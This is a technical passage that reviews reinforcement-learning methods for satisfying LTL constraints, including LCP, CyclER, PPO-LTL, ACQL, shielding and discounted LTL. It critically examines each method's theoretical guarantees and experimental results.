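LCP requires a generative model that returns samples for every state, including states the agent would rarely reach. Repeatedly placing a physical robot in each state is impractical, so in practice the user needs a simulator, and the theorem then applies to the simulator rather than the robot. The user also has to know β and cannot confirm its value from data.

Costs have to be positive because an agent could otherwise stay forever in a zero-cost loop outside the AMECs instead of taking the route to one. Adding a small artificial cost to every action removes this problem, but the bound's term for the route has c_min² in its denominator, so an artificial cost of 0.01 makes that term 10,000 times larger than a minimum cost of 1 would.

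For a designer who cares only about the long-run average cost, a corollary states that the policy also minimises that cost for every weight λ above some λ*. The proof sets λ* to the highest possible J divided by the smallest gap in average cost between the best policy and any other. The designer knows neither quantity. With randomised policies, the gap can also be arbitrarily small, so the formula gives a finite λ* only if the comparison covers finitely many policies. Choosing a very large λ to be safe greatly increases the term for the route, because B has to be at least λc_max. Once λ dominates B, multiplying λ by ten multiplies that term by 10,000.

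The state and action sets must be finite. Voloshin and colleagues leave continuous spaces and function approximation to future work. Shah and colleagues, including Voloshin, later addressed the problem with neural networks, using a different method.

### How LCP performed

Voloshin and colleagues tested LCP in several small environments, with 20 or 40 random seeds for each. They compared it with LCRL, the Q-learning method from Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening's *Logically-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which rewards the agent only for satisfying the formula. They also ran a "shaped" version of LCRL that also uses the cost to guide the agent.

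In the paper's version of Pacman, the agent has to collect food on a 5-by-8 grid and always avoid a ghost, which chases the agent with probability 0.4 at each step and otherwise moves at random. A run succeeds if the agent collects the food and avoids the ghost for 100 steps. LCP found a good policy from about 66,000 samples, or about 11 for each of the roughly 6,000 state-action pairs. By the paper's estimate, the theory requires about 350 samples per pair just to find the AMECs. The success probability approached 1 much faster with LCP than with either version of LCRL.

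With 11 samples, a transition that has probability 0.1 goes unobserved 31% of the time. LCP may therefore have planned with an incomplete graph. Its success shows that this environment tolerates missing transitions, but doesn't show that the theorem applied. The settings list a single error for each environment, and for Pacman the error is 3 and B = 100. A limit of 3 on the error in a probability is vacuous, because that error can never exceed 1.

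The mountain car task requires a car to build up momentum by driving back and forth until it can climb a hill. The experimenters divided its positions and velocities into 32 intervals each, which gives 1,024 cells, each treated as a state. To sample a transition, they drew a position and a velocity at random from the current cell. LCP's success probability again rose to 1. Shaped LCRL, which got extra reward for accelerating in the direction of travel, did fairly well, but plain LCRL failed to learn. The discretised model only approximates a real car, whose next position depends on exactly where it is within a cell. Some transitions between cells may also be very rare, which makes it hard to find a valid β.

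In Safe Delivery, LCP found the best policy, under which half of all packets are stolen, and LCRL without shaping came close. Shaping made LCRL worse here, probably because the agent already learns after a single step whether it has broken the rule.

These comparisons favour LCP in one respect, because it can query any state directly, whereas LCRL must reach a state to learn about it. In LCRL's own tests on a Pacman game with several ghosts, *Logically-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* reports a stable winning policy after almost 20,000 episodes, while ordinary Q-learning won only occasionally. The LCP experiments also provide little evidence about how LCP handles cost. Every action costs 1 in all of the environments, so every policy has the same average cost, and only the time to reach an AMEC can differ.

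### Why a correct policy can be extremely slow

The example of a robot that walks between the office and the coffee room shows a weakness of the guarantee. LCP's policy for GF(o ∧ XF c) makes the robot stand still most of the time and occasionally take a random action. Voloshin and colleagues note that one round between the two rooms may take exponential time.

For example, if standing in the office costs less than any other action, the computed policy leads back to the office from every square. The robot can then reach a coffee room four squares away only by making about four random moves in a row in the right direction. With five actions and η = 0.01, each such move has probability 0.002, so the robot needs about 60 billion steps. Every additional square multiplies this by 500. The policy still has the only two properties that the theorem guarantees. It satisfies the formula with probability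 1, because the robot eventually makes every round, and its average cost is close to the minimum.

A formula with deadlines prevents such delays. Voloshin and colleagues also tried

G((c → XXXXX o) ∧ (o → XXXXX c)) ∧ X o,

which requires the robot to be in the office after one step and in the other room exactly five steps after each visit to either room. LCP learned to complete a round every ten steps, even from few samples. LCRL learned very little, because an episode ended as soon as the robot missed a deadline.

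However, if the robot's wheels can slip, each round may have a fixed chance of missing a deadline. However small that chance is, the robot is then certain to miss a deadline eventually, so every policy satisfies the formula with probability 0 and maximising satisfaction no longer distinguishes between policies. In that case, it is safer to keep the original formula and choose a cost that favours frequent visits.

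### Satisfying the constraint in a single run

LCP's guarantee applies to the policy it returns after collecting data from a simulator. *Learning-Based Mean-Payoff Optimization in an Unknown MDP under Omega-Regular Constraints* (Křetínský, Pérez and Raskin, 2018) had earlier given proven guarantees for an agent that learns during one infinite run, without a simulator or resets. The agent maximises its mean payoff (long-run average reward) while satisfying a parity condition. It must know the transition graph and a lower bound on the non-zero transition probabilities, but it learns the probabilities and rewards as it goes.

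An agent that knows the graph can rule out in advance every state from which no policy satisfies the constraint with probability 1. If the constraint only forbids certain states, the agent can then learn as usual among the remaining ones. For a recurrence constraint, this is not enough, because the agent could avoid every ruled-out state and still never visit the coffee room again.

In an end component where visiting every state infinitely often satisfies the constraint, the agent keeps exploring. It first acts at random for long enough to estimate the model, then computes a policy with the highest mean payoff. After that, it alternates forever between a long stretch of this policy and a short stretch of random actions. Each random stretch has some chance of reaching the required state, so the agent reaches it infinitely often with probability 1. If the stretches of the computed policy are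 long enough, exploration lowers the mean payoff only slightly, and the payoff is within ε of the optimum with probability at least 1 − γ. The user chooses γ, which serves the same purpose as LCP's η. If the data are misleading, the agent still satisfies the constraint but may get a lower payoff, whereas LCP may have learned the wrong graph and so lose both guarantees.

This agent needs only finite memory. An agent with unlimited memory can keep improving its estimates and explore less and less often, which lets it satisfy the constraint and attain exactly the optimal mean payoff, both with probability 1. In the example with the two loops, the unlimited-memory agent would learn to reach an average cost of exactly 4.

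Křetínský and colleagues also consider a stricter requirement, under which every possible run must satisfy the constraint, including runs that have probability 0. An agent that relies on random exploration does not meet this requirement, since it could in principle keep missing a required state forever. They therefore add a fallback policy that forces satisfaction, if one exists. The agent switches to the fallback permanently after too many misses in a row. The number of misses that triggers the switch grows over time, which keeps the probability of ever switching small. For example, suppose each exploration has a 50% chance of missing the state. If 8 misses in a row trigger the switch at first, then 9, then 10, and so on, the probability of ever switching is at most 1/256 + 1/512 + … = 1/128.

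Stronger combinations are provably impossible in general. For example, an agent may face two buildings with unknown payoffs and a rule against crossing the yard between them infinitely often. It has to settle in one building after finitely many visits, and the data it has by then may be misleading. It can therefore be near-optimal with high probability, but it cannot guarantee near-optimality with probability 1, or exact optimality with high probability.

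Compared with LCP, the method of Křetínský and colleagues has two limitations. The constraint must be satisfiable with probability 1, and in an environment with several end components the payoff guarantee covers only the component in which the run ends up. The paper leaves open which component the agent should head for. Its bound on the amount of exploration is also exponential in the number of states, because an agent that moves at random may need exponentially many steps to reach a particular state. LCP avoids this wait by using a generative model, but its own bound becomes exponential at the worst-case value of B.

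### Constraints with a deadline

Time limits make the constraint easier to handle. Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo have studied LTL over finite traces, in which a formula is true or false of a run that ends. Their work includes partially observable environments, where the agent does not see its exact state, and *Optimal Control of Logically Constrained Partially Observable and Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes* (2023) also considers several agents. As with finitary formulas, a reward of 1 for acceptance makes the satisfaction probability an expected reward, so a constrained MDP can express a threshold on it. This logic cannot express the robot's endless rounds.

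*Probabilistic Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Constraints in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Policy-Switching* (Lin, Yüksel and colleagues, 2024) uses time-bounded formulas to obtain compliance while the agent learns to collect reward. The agent must satisfy its formula with at least a chosen probability in every episode, including the first. The user must know which transitions are possible and which have a probability of at least 1 − ε, for some known ε.

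The algorithm uses this information to build a cautious policy that always moves towards acceptance along the shortest path of likely transitions. It also computes a lower bound on the policy's success probability by assuming the least favourable transition probabilities at each step, so the user can check before the first episode whether the policy is good enough. A quick formula gives one bound, and a slower recursive calculation gives a tighter one. For one starting point in a two-part delivery task, the bounds were 0.36 and 0.80.

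Before each episode, the algorithm chooses at random between the cautious policy and ordinary reward learning. It uses the cautious policy with probability

min( 1, required probability / estimated success probability ),

where the estimate is a lower confidence limit based on the cautious policy's record so far. Suppose the required probability is 0.7 and the cautious policy has succeeded in 95 of 100 episodes. At the 99% confidence level the lower limit is 0.86, so the agent is cautious in about 81% of episodes and free to learn in the rest. Even if it breaks the rule in every free episode, the overall probability of satisfaction is still at least 0.7, provided that the confidence limit is correct.

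In the tests, a robot on an 8-by-8 grid had to pick up an item, deliver it and return to base within fixed time windows. Each move went as intended 90% of the time. Over 1,000 episodes, the satisfaction rate stayed close to the required level. The robot also collected more reward than under an earlier method by Aksaray and colleagues, which kept the satisfaction rate higher than necessary. Overstating ε reduced the reward under the earlier method but hardly affected it under the new one.

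The guarantee applies to every episode, but only before the random choice between cautious and free learning. Once the algorithm has chosen free learning, nothing limits the risk in that episode. The 99% confidence also applies to each estimate separately, and the algorithm computes a new estimate after every cautious episode, so the chance that at least one is too high can exceed 1%. Lin and colleagues prove nothing about how close the reward comes to the best that the constraint allows. Their algorithm learns a policy for reward alone and alternates it with the cautious one, so it may miss a single policy that collects the reward on the way to the delivery.

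## Deep reinforcement learning under LTL constraints

LCP counts the transitions observed for each action in each state, so it needs a finite set of states. A robot that measures positions, speeds and distances on continuous scales has infinitely many possible states. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, a function with thousands or millions of adjustable parameters that turns measurements into an action or a distribution over actions. Training adjusts the parameters in small steps that seem to increase the expected reward. The network can choose actions in states that did not appear in training, but proofs that count samples per state no longer apply.

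Three claims about such a system need separate evidence: that any policy maximising the objective solves the constrained problem, that the optimiser finds such a policy, and that the policy produced by training meets the constraint.

### Turning the constraint into a penalty

Training of this kind needs a single number to increase. Lagrangian relaxation supplies one by subtracting a penalty for violations from the reward. If J_R(π) is the expected reward of a policy, J_C(π) its expected violation cost and d the highest cost allowed, the objective is

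J_R(π) − λ( J_C(π) − d ).

The multiplier λ ≥ 0 weights the penalty. The user can fix λ in advance, or the algorithm can learn it by raising it when the measured cost exceeds the limit d and lowering it, but never below zero, when the cost is below d. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025) describes the Lagrangian approach as the most common in constrained reinforcement learning. The solution to the Lagrangian problem is a saddle point, where the policy is optimal for λ and λ is the worst case for that policy.

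The parcel robot with three routes shows why a learned multiplier λ does not guarantee a compliant policy. Suppose the robot may break its rule on at most 5% of trips. When λ is below about 10.5, its best route is the short cut, which breaks the rule on 40% of trips, so λ rises. Above 10.5, its best route is the landing, which breaks the rule on 2% of trips, so λ falls, but more slowly. If the robot always takes the best route for the current λ, it spends about 8% of its training on the short cut. The violation rate averaged over training is exactly 5%, but a user who stops training at an arbitrary moment has about an 8% chance of keeping the short-cut policy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explicitly warns that a policy may violate its constraints while the multiplier is still adapting.

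### CyclER: a fixed weight and a reward for partial progress

CyclER (Cycle Experience Replay), which Shah and colleagues published in its final form in 2025, uses a fixed weight. It maximises

R(π) + λU(π),

where R(π) is the expected discounted reward and U(π) is a surrogate for satisfaction. In its basic form, U pays 1 for each visit to an accepting state and applies eventual discounting, which discounts by the number of such visits and not by time. As described earlier, Shah and colleagues prove that for a large enough λ every maximiser of this sum also solves the constrained problem with U in place of the satisfaction probability, provided that a gap separates the highest value of U from all lower ones.

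The gap always exists if there are only finitely many policies. Shah and colleagues also construct an infinite class that has one. In their example, the agent outputs a number between 0 and 1, and the task is to output exactly 1 infinitely often. One policy always outputs 1, and all the others output values close to 0. The policies that a neural network can represent are usually not separated like this. If small changes in the parameters change U only slightly, some policies score just below the maximum and there is no gap.

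Even with the right objective, training can fail because the basic surrogate rarely gives a reward. In FlatWorld, one of the test environments, an agent moves around a plane and must repeatedly visit a red, a yellow and a green region without ever entering a blue one. It receives no reward for satisfaction until it has visited all three, which random movement seldom achieves. Small purple regions give an ordinary reward immediately, so the agent learns to stay among them and never encounters the reward for satisfaction. Increasing λ doesn't help, because it multiplies a reward that does not occur in the data.

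CyclER instead rewards progress through the automaton. Before training, it lists all the paths from the initial automaton state to an accepting state, and all the cycles from an accepting state to an accepting state, leaving out those with unnecessary loops. Each transition on a path or cycle with k transitions gives a reward of 1/k. For the office robot, the cycle q₂, q₀, q₁, q₂ has three transitions, so the robot receives 1/3 for leaving the coffee room, 1/3 for reaching the office and 1/3 for returning with the round complete.

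The algorithm cannot choose one cycle in advance, because that cycle may be impossible in the environment. The FlatWorld automaton, for example, contains a path that requires the agent to be in the yellow and green regions at the same time. CyclER therefore waits until the agent reaches an accepting state or the episode ends, computes the total reward the agent would have earned under each path or cycle, and assigns the rewards from the one with the highest total. If the agent has visited red and then green, it earns nothing under a path that requires all three regions at once, and 1/2 under a path that requires red first and then yellow and green together. It earns 2/3 under the path red, green, yellow, so CyclER uses that path's rewards.

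Each transition gives a reward only once between visits to accepting states. Otherwise, an agent could repeat a loop that shares transitions with an accepting cycle and collect rewards forever without completing the task. The network also takes as input a record of the transitions already taken, since the remaining rewards depend on it.

A second theorem connects this denser reward with the formula. A satisfying run completes cycles forever and earns 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). Shah and colleagues assume that a failing run visits accepting states only a limited number of times, with one bound M for all policies. Then

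V(π) ≤ (1 − γ)U(π) ≤ V(π) + 1 − γ^(M+1),

so a policy that maximises U has a satisfaction probability within 1 − γ^(M+1) of V_max. For M = 10, an error of at most 0.05 requires γ of about 0.9954. The experiments list discount factors of 0.98 and 0.99. If these also apply to the satisfaction reward, the errors for M = 10 are 0.20 and 0.10.

The bound M is a strong assumption because it has to cover every policy. Suppose the robot takes its short cut, which carries a 1% risk of a fall into the basement, on a fraction η of its rounds. It is certain to fall eventually, but it completes about 100/η rounds first. Since η can be arbitrarily small, no M covers all of these policies. When η is small, the policy earns almost as much reward as one that never takes the short cut, although its satisfaction probability is 0. The exact maximiser still avoids the short cut, but a nearly optimal network might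 not.

### Measuring how close the agent is

Rewarding transitions is not enough when even one transition is hard to achieve. Quantitative semantics replaces true and false with numbers that measure how close a formula is to holding. "The robot is in the office" might have the value −8 when the robot is 8 metres away and 0 when it arrives. "And" takes the minimum of two values, "or" the maximum, F the maximum over time and G the minimum over time.

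Applying this directly to a recurrence formula gives a poor reward. It produces one number for a whole run, so the learner cannot tell which actions helped. It also gives no meaningful advantage to a run that completes the task three times over a run that completes it once. CyclER applies the numbers only to the label that triggers the next automaton transition. Moving from state s to s′ pays

( ρ(s′) − ρ(s) ) / ( (ρ_max − ρ_min) · k ),

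where ρ is the closeness value for that label and k is again the length of the cycle. On a cycle of length 3, with closeness ranging from −10 to 0, one metre of progress pays 1/30.

The proof of the second theorem relies on each completed cycle earning a reward of exactly 1. With the closeness reward, the amount depends on the distances between the regions, so the proof does not apply. Shah and colleagues used the closeness reward in two of their three environments.

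### What CyclER achieved

The experiments use proximal policy optimisation (PPO) to train the networks, a standard method that limits how far one batch of data can change the policy. FlatWorld uses the basic CyclER reward. In ZonesEnv, a simulated robot with distance sensors has to keep visiting four coloured zones, and hazard areas reduce its ordinary reward. In ButtonsEnv, the robot has to keep pressing two buttons without touching moving obstacles, and the bonus in certain regions can draw it away from this task.

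The main baseline is LCER (Voloshin, Verma and Yue, 2023), which gives a reward only at accepting states. TLTL and BHNR are older rewards based on quantitative semantics. The table lists the average number of accepting visits per run, followed by the ordinary reward.

| Method | FlatWorld | ZonesEnv | ButtonsEnv |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyclER | 2.0; 45.3 | 1.8; −27.8 | 2.6; 30.4 |
| LCER | 0.0; 103.4 | 0.0; −3.8 | 0.0; 118.8 |
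| LCER without the ordinary reward | 0.8; 30.8 | 0.0; −2.7 | 0.6; 13.2 |
| TLTL | not tested | 0.0; −4.0 | 0.0; 9.6 |
| BHNR | not tested | 0.0; −0.8 | 0.0; 35.8 |

LCER collected more ordinary reward in every environment but never completed the task. Its weight λ was 1,000, larger than any CyclER used, which supports the diagnosis that the LTL reward was too rare rather than too small. CyclER still needed a suitable weight. In FlatWorld, its agent averaged no accepting visits at λ = 100 or 200, but 2.0 at 300 and 2.1 at 400. With a discount factor of 0.98 and rewards between 0 and 1, the theorem requires λ to exceed 50 divided by the gap, so the chosen value of 400 is large enough only if the gap, which nobody measured, is larger than 0.125.

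In another FlatWorld run, an agent that ignored the ordinary reward made 2.2 accepting visits and collected a reward of 27.4, while an agent that pursued both visits and reward made 2.0 visits and collected 45.3. In this case, the combined objective worked as intended, increasing the reward with little or no reduction in accepting visits.

These figures come from the best policies found in training, evaluated over 50 runs. An average of two accepting visits shows that the agent can complete its task and start again, but no finite run can show that it will continue forever. The averages also do not distinguish slow progress from violations of the safety rule. For CyclER, theorems support the choice of objective under assumptions that a neural network may not meet. No theorem shows that PPO reaches the optimum, and the evidence about compliance is experimental.

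CyclER also depends on the formula having useful intermediate steps. For FG a without a closeness measure, it gives reward no more often than the older reward schemes do. The number of cycles can also grow quickly, though it stayed small here, with 44 for the eight-state ZonesEnv automaton.

### PPO-LTL: a learned weight and a cost for violations

In *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) express LTL formulas as costs. Their algorithm, PPO-LTL, translates each rule into an LDBA that runs alongside the environment as a monitor. When a transition signals a violation, the monitor issues a cost based on the rule's importance. For goals, the cost stays high until the agent reaches them. The algorithm learns the multipliers and maximises reward subject to a limit on the expected discounted cost.

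At each update, PPO estimates the advantage of an action, which is how much better it is than the policy's average. PPO-LTL subtracts the estimated cost advantages, each multiplied by its λ_k. It then changes each multiplier to

λ_k ← max( 0, λ_k + α(Ĵ_k − d_k) ),

where Ĵ_k is the measured cost of rule k, d_k is its limit and α is a learning rate. With α = 0.01, a limit of 0.05 and a measured cost of 0.25, the multiplier rises by 0.002.

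The convergence theorem treats PPO as a noisy and biased version of an exact gradient method. It bounds how strongly an exact update would still change the policy's parameters and the multiplier, each averaged over T training steps. Both averages would be zero at a stationary point, where no small change helps. Parts of the bounds shrink like 1/√T, but others stay the same however long training lasts, including terms that grow with the largest possible gradient and the largest possible difference between the cost and its limit. The multiplier's average can never exceed that largest difference, so the theorem improves on the trivial bound on that average by at most a constant factor.

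Reaching a stationary point would not ensure compliance either. The proof assumes a maximum value for the multiplier λ, so λ can stop changing at that maximum while the cost is still above its limit. A stationary point also need not be the best policy, because a neural network's objective generally has many stationary points. Zhang and colleagues also do not prove that a policy within the cost limit satisfies the formula with any particular probability.

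They tested two settings of PPO-LTL in their own version of ZonesEnv and in the driving simulator CARLA, with three random seeds.

| Method | ZonesEnv reward | ZonesEnv wall hits | CARLA collision rate | CARLA route completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 17.95 | 3.7% | 0.262 ± 0.115 | 0.013 |
| PPO-Mask | 10.14 | 6.0% | 0.408 ± 0.058 | 0.010 |
| PPO-Shielding | 15.92 | 12.0% | 0.267 ± 0.056 | 0.072 |
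| PPO-Lagrangian | 23.23 | 6.0% | 0.233 ± 0.089 | 0.077 |
| PPO-LTL-A | 17.86 | 4.3% | 0.143 ± 0.110 | 0.077 |
| PPO-LTL-B | 18.61 | 4.7% | 0.170 ± 0.148 | 0.236 |

PPO-LTL-A had the lowest average collision rate in CARLA, and PPO-LTL-B completed the largest share of its routes. However, the spreads are too wide to rank the methods from three seeds. When Zhang and colleagues removed the collision rule from PPO-LTL, the collision rate was 0.159, close to the rate with the rule. One variant with only a loose collision rule and no temporal formula completed 0.269 of its routes on average, more than PPO-LTL-B, though with a spread of 0.297.

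In ZonesEnv, ordinary PPO hit walls least often. Zhang and colleagues argue that PPO-Lagrangian's high reward is deceptive because the method ignores temporal rules. They report a violation cost of 56.98 for it but give no such figure for PPO-LTL. PPO-LTL's multipliers in ZonesEnv ended at 0.0048 and 0.0018, so a violation cost of 1 then counted for less than 0.005 of reward, and the constraint had very little influence on the policy. In CARLA, PPO-LTL-A had a cost limit of 0.02 and a reported cost of 0.25. If both are on the same scale, PPO-LTL-A, which had the lowest collision rate, exceeded its limit more than tenfold.

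### Why a limit on expected cost does not limit the probability of violation

Even if PPO-LTL had met its limit exactly, its users would not know how likely a violation was. In the earlier example, the landing and the short cut had the same expected number of steps in the stairwell but very different probabilities of entering it. Counting only the first violation makes the expected undiscounted cost equal to the probability of a violation, but discounting separates the two again, because a violation at step t adds γ^t to the discounted cost. With γ = 0.99, a policy that is certain to first break its rule at step 500 has an expected discounted cost of 0.0066 and meets a limit of 0.01.

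The limit does restrict early violations. Any violation within the first T steps costs at least γ^T, so

Pr[ violation within T steps ] ≤ d / γ^T.

For d = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 2.7% for the first 100 steps. After 459 steps it exceeds 1 and becomes vacuous. A positive limit d therefore gives no bound for a rule that must hold forever.

Averaging over time instead of discounting has a similar weakness. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) shows that a high average share of safe steps is necessary but not sufficient for a high probability of staying safe. For example, an agent that breaks its rule for one step in every 100-step run is safe 99% of the time but never completes a safe run.

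For runs of fixed length, a bound on expected cost can be sufficient to keep the probability of any violation in steps 0 to T at most δ. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assigns a cost of 1 − δ/(T + 1) to each unsafe step and −δ/(T + 1) to each safe one. If the expected undiscounted total is at most zero, the expected number of unsafe steps is at most δ, and therefore so is the probability of a violation. If the costs are discounted by a factor γ, this probability may exceed δ by an amount of order δT(1 − γ). The condition also excludes some acceptable policies. For δ = 0.1, it excludes the landing, which breaks the rule on only 2% of trips but has 0.4 expected steps in the stairwell. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes direct constraints on the probability as difficult to solve, which is why most work relies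 on approximations or extra assumptions.

Direct constraints can also give controllers an incentive to use up their permitted probability of failure to lower cost, as *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) describes. In the simplest test, runs that broke the rule cost 0.96 on average, while runs that kept it cost 16.38. Counting only the cost of runs that kept the rule removed most of this incentive, and the average cost of runs that broke it rose to 6.85.

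### Automaton Constrained Q-Learning: the worst moment of a run

Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi (2025), in *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning*, constrain the worst moment of a run instead of the sum of its violation costs. Their method, ACQL, covers formulas that a deterministic Büchi automaton can express, including safety, reachability and recurrence formulas but not stability formulas such as FG a. It therefore covers the office robot's task.

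ACQL separates what the agent must avoid from what it must reach. In each automaton state, it finds the transitions that lead to dead ends, from which the automaton can no longer accept, and turns their labels into conditions to avoid. The remaining transitions provide subgoals. Because the conditions depend on the automaton state, they can change during a task. For example, a robot that must stay out of a room until it has collected a key can enter the room afterwards.

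The algorithm learns two values for each action. The reward value Q_r estimates the discounted number of steps spent in accepting automaton states. To learn it from failures, ACQL uses hindsight experience replay, which relabels an unsuccessful run as if the place it reached had been the goal. The safety value Q_c estimates the lowest safety margin that will occur from now on, where the margin c is positive while the condition holds and negative when the agent violates it. The update moves Q_c(s, a) towards

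γ_c · min( c(s, a), Q_c(s′, a′) ) + (1 − γ_c) · c(s, a),

where s′ and a′ are the next state and action and γ_c rises towards 1 during training. The method comes from reachability analysis in control theory, which computes the states from which a system can stay safe. The agent chooses the action with the highest Q_r among those with Q_c > 0.

Manganaris and colleagues prove that both values converge to the optimal ones with probability 1 if there are finitely many states and actions, every state-action pair is updated infinitely often, and the learning rates shrink at suitably different speeds. Every state must also have an action with a sufficient safety value. ACQL is the only one of these three deep methods whose updates are proven to converge to the optimum, but the proof covers tables of values, not the neural networks used in the experiments. The implementation also keeps γ_c slightly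 below 1, because the safety estimates were otherwise inaccurate.

Even an optimal policy is guaranteed to follow the rule only when nothing is random, because a positive lowest margin then means that the agent never breaks the rule. In a random environment, the constraint applies to the expected lowest margin. If the lowest margin is 0.5 in 80% of runs and −0.5 in the rest, its expectation is 0.3, and the policy satisfies the constraint despite breaking the rule in 20% of runs.

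Randomness can also make the learned value too high. Suppose the margin is 0.1 now and 1 at the next step, after which it stays at either 1 or −0.5 with equal probability. The minimum margin is then either 0.1 or −0.5, which averages to −0.2. With γ_c = 1, the update instead averages the two possible final margins to get 0.25, then takes the minimum of 0.25 and 0.1. The result is 0.1, so the agent accepts an action that the constraint should exclude. The reward value has a separate limitation because it is a discounted count of accepting steps, not the satisfaction probability.

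The experiments used a simulated point mass, a quadcopter and a four-legged robot on five tasks, with five million interactions and five seeds. The formulas defined all the obstacles, so the agents had to learn about them from the safety margins rather than collisions. On the three tasks with safety rules, ACQL succeeded in 60% to 100% of evaluation runs, depending on the robot and the task. A hierarchical method that penalised violations reached at most 15%, and a reward machine method that ended the run after a violation reached at most 3.8%. Replacing the worst-moment constraint with a discounted sum of costs reduced ACQL's average success on the safety tasks from 75.4% to 4.6%. Without hindsight replay, its average success on all tasks except the endless loop fell from 91.5% to 12.9%.

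On the task of looping endlessly between two goals, an evaluation run counted as successful if the robot completed at least one loop in 1,000 steps and never broke the safety rule. The success rates were 62.5%, 82.5% and 77.5%. On a separate task, a policy for a robot arm in a storage cabinet succeeded in all 16 simulated runs, and Manganaris and colleagues then used it on the real arm. At the 95% confidence level, 16 successes in 16 runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 17%.

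During training, ACQL sometimes explores by choosing actions at random, without using either value. The safety value therefore offers no protection in this phase, and neither does a learned multiplier.

### Shielding: blocking actions before they cause harm

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, use a shield to guarantee compliance during training. The shield is a separate program that either gives the agent a list of safe actions before each decision or replaces an unsafe action after the agent has chosen it. Since the shield does not depend on what the network has learned, the guarantee holds from the first step and for any learning algorithm.

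To build the shield, the designer provides a safety rule and a simplified model of the environment. The model needs no probabilities, but it has to include everything the real environment can do. The algorithm treats the environment as an opponent. It starts with the states in which the agent has broken the rule, adds every state in which each available action could lead into this set, and repeats this until the set stops growing. In every remaining state, the agent has at least one action that keeps it outside the set whatever the environment does, and the shield permits exactly those actions. The shield therefore intervenes before a violation becomes unavoidable, as in Alshiekh and colleagues' example of a car that has to brake long before it reaches the edge of a cliff.

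A shield's guarantee holds only as far as its model is accurate. If the model omits the fact that a robot's wheels can slip sideways, the shield lets the robot drive along the edge of a stairwell. The PPO-Shielding baseline of Zhang and colleagues hit walls 12% of the time in ZonesEnv, the highest rate of any method there, which they attribute to the continuous dynamics. A shield built from a correct model to prevent wall hits would have prevented all of them. ACQL and CyclER need no such model, which is a large part of their appeal for robots whose dynamics nobody has modelled.

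A correct shield can also be too strict, because it blocks actions with a one-in-a-million risk of violation as well as those with a high risk. If the robot could slip into the stairwell from the only corridor to the coffee room, the shield blocks that corridor and the robot never fetches coffee. If every action in the initial state carries some risk, no shield exists. A limit on the probability of violation would permit the trip in both cases.

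Shields of this kind enforce only safety rules, since no single action violates a recurrence formula. A designer can shield the robot against the stairwell and train it with CyclER to keep walking between the office and the coffee room. The shield then guarantees that the robot avoids the stairwell, but whether it keeps visiting both rooms depends on what the network has learned.

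## Discounted LTL, in which the logic itself is discounted

No fixed amount of data is enough for most LTL formulas, because their truth can depend on events arbitrarily far in the future. Discounted LTL removes this obstacle by keeping the syntax of LTL but giving every run a score between 0 and 1, with later events counting for less. *Discounting in LTL* (Almagor, Boker and Kupferman, 2014) introduced the logic to grade the quality of hardware and software. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur and colleagues) adapted it to reinforcement learning.

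Rules such as "every request eventually gets a response" originally motivated discounted LTL. Ordinary LTL treats a server that answers within two steps and one that takes a million steps as equally correct. A deadline would separate them, but a server that missed it by one step would then fail as badly as one that never answered. Almagor and colleagues argue that the difference between an early and a late response is gradual, and that the score should reflect this.

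### How a formula gets its score

Alur and colleagues attach a discount factor λ, smaller than 1, to every temporal operator. The score of a formula on a run follows from the scores of its parts:

- An atomic proposition scores 1 if it holds now and 0 if it does not.
- ¬φ scores 1 minus the score of φ.
- φ ∨ ψ scores the larger of the two scores, and φ ∧ ψ the smaller.
- X φ scores λ times the score of φ from the next step on.
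- φ U ψ scores the largest value, over all steps i, of the minimum of λⁱ · (score of ψ from step i) and λʲ · (score of φ from step j) for every j before i.

The operators F and G abbreviate the same formulas as in ordinary LTL, so F p scores λⁿ if p first holds at step n, and G p scores 1 − λⁿ if p first fails at step n. With λ = 0.99, reaching the office at step 10 scores 0.90 and reaching it at step 100 scores 0.37. Staying out of the stairwell for 100 steps scores 0.63, and staying out for 500 steps scores 0.993. The value of a policy is its expected score.

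The 2014 version of the logic also allows other discount functions, such as 1/(i + 1), and lets a designer mix discounted and ordinary operators in one formula. Mixing them brings back some of the difficulties of ordinary LTL. For example, suppose the robot's task is G(F o ∧ F c), with only the two F operators discounted. The score is then λ raised to the length of the robot's longest wait for either room. If every move has some chance of failing, arbitrarily long waits occur with probability 1, so every policy scores 0.

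A formula that mixes ordinary and discounted operators may also have no best run. One example is F p ∧ G ¬p with an ordinary F and a discounted G. A run that first reaches p at step n scores 1 − λⁿ, which rises towards 1 as n grows, but a run that never reaches p scores 0. Nakagawa and Hasuo (2014), in *Near-Optimal Scheduling for LTL with Future Discounting*, therefore look for a run whose score is within a chosen margin of the optimum. If both operators are discounted with λ = 0.99, the score is the smaller of λⁿ and 1 − λⁿ, which is highest at n = 69.

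Almagor and colleagues judge a known system by its worst run. For exponential discounting, checking whether that run's score reaches a given threshold takes polynomial space, as model checking for ordinary LTL does. This result doesn't settle how to find a good policy, because a policy's value is an average over runs. If the logic also has an operator that averages the scores of two formulas, no algorithm can decide in general whether a formula exceeds a given score on every run.

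### What the PAC theorem proves

Alur and colleagues prove that discounted LTL has a PAC-MDP algorithm, in the sense of a bound on mistakes, without any prior knowledge of the transition probabilities. The proof uses the fact that two runs with the same first T steps have scores that differ by at most about λᵀ, where λ is the largest discount factor in the formula. To keep this difference below ε, it is enough to take

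T ≥ log ε / log λ.

For ε = 0.1 and λ = 0.99, T is 230. The algorithm only has to act well for the first 230 steps, because nothing later can change the score by more than 0.1.

The score may depend on the whole sequence of labels, so the proof unrolls the environment for T steps, with a separate state for every possible history of labels, and gives the formula's score as a reward at the last step. An existing PAC algorithm for finite-horizon rewards then finds a policy within ε of the best for the unrolled problem. This policy is within 2ε of the best for the formula.

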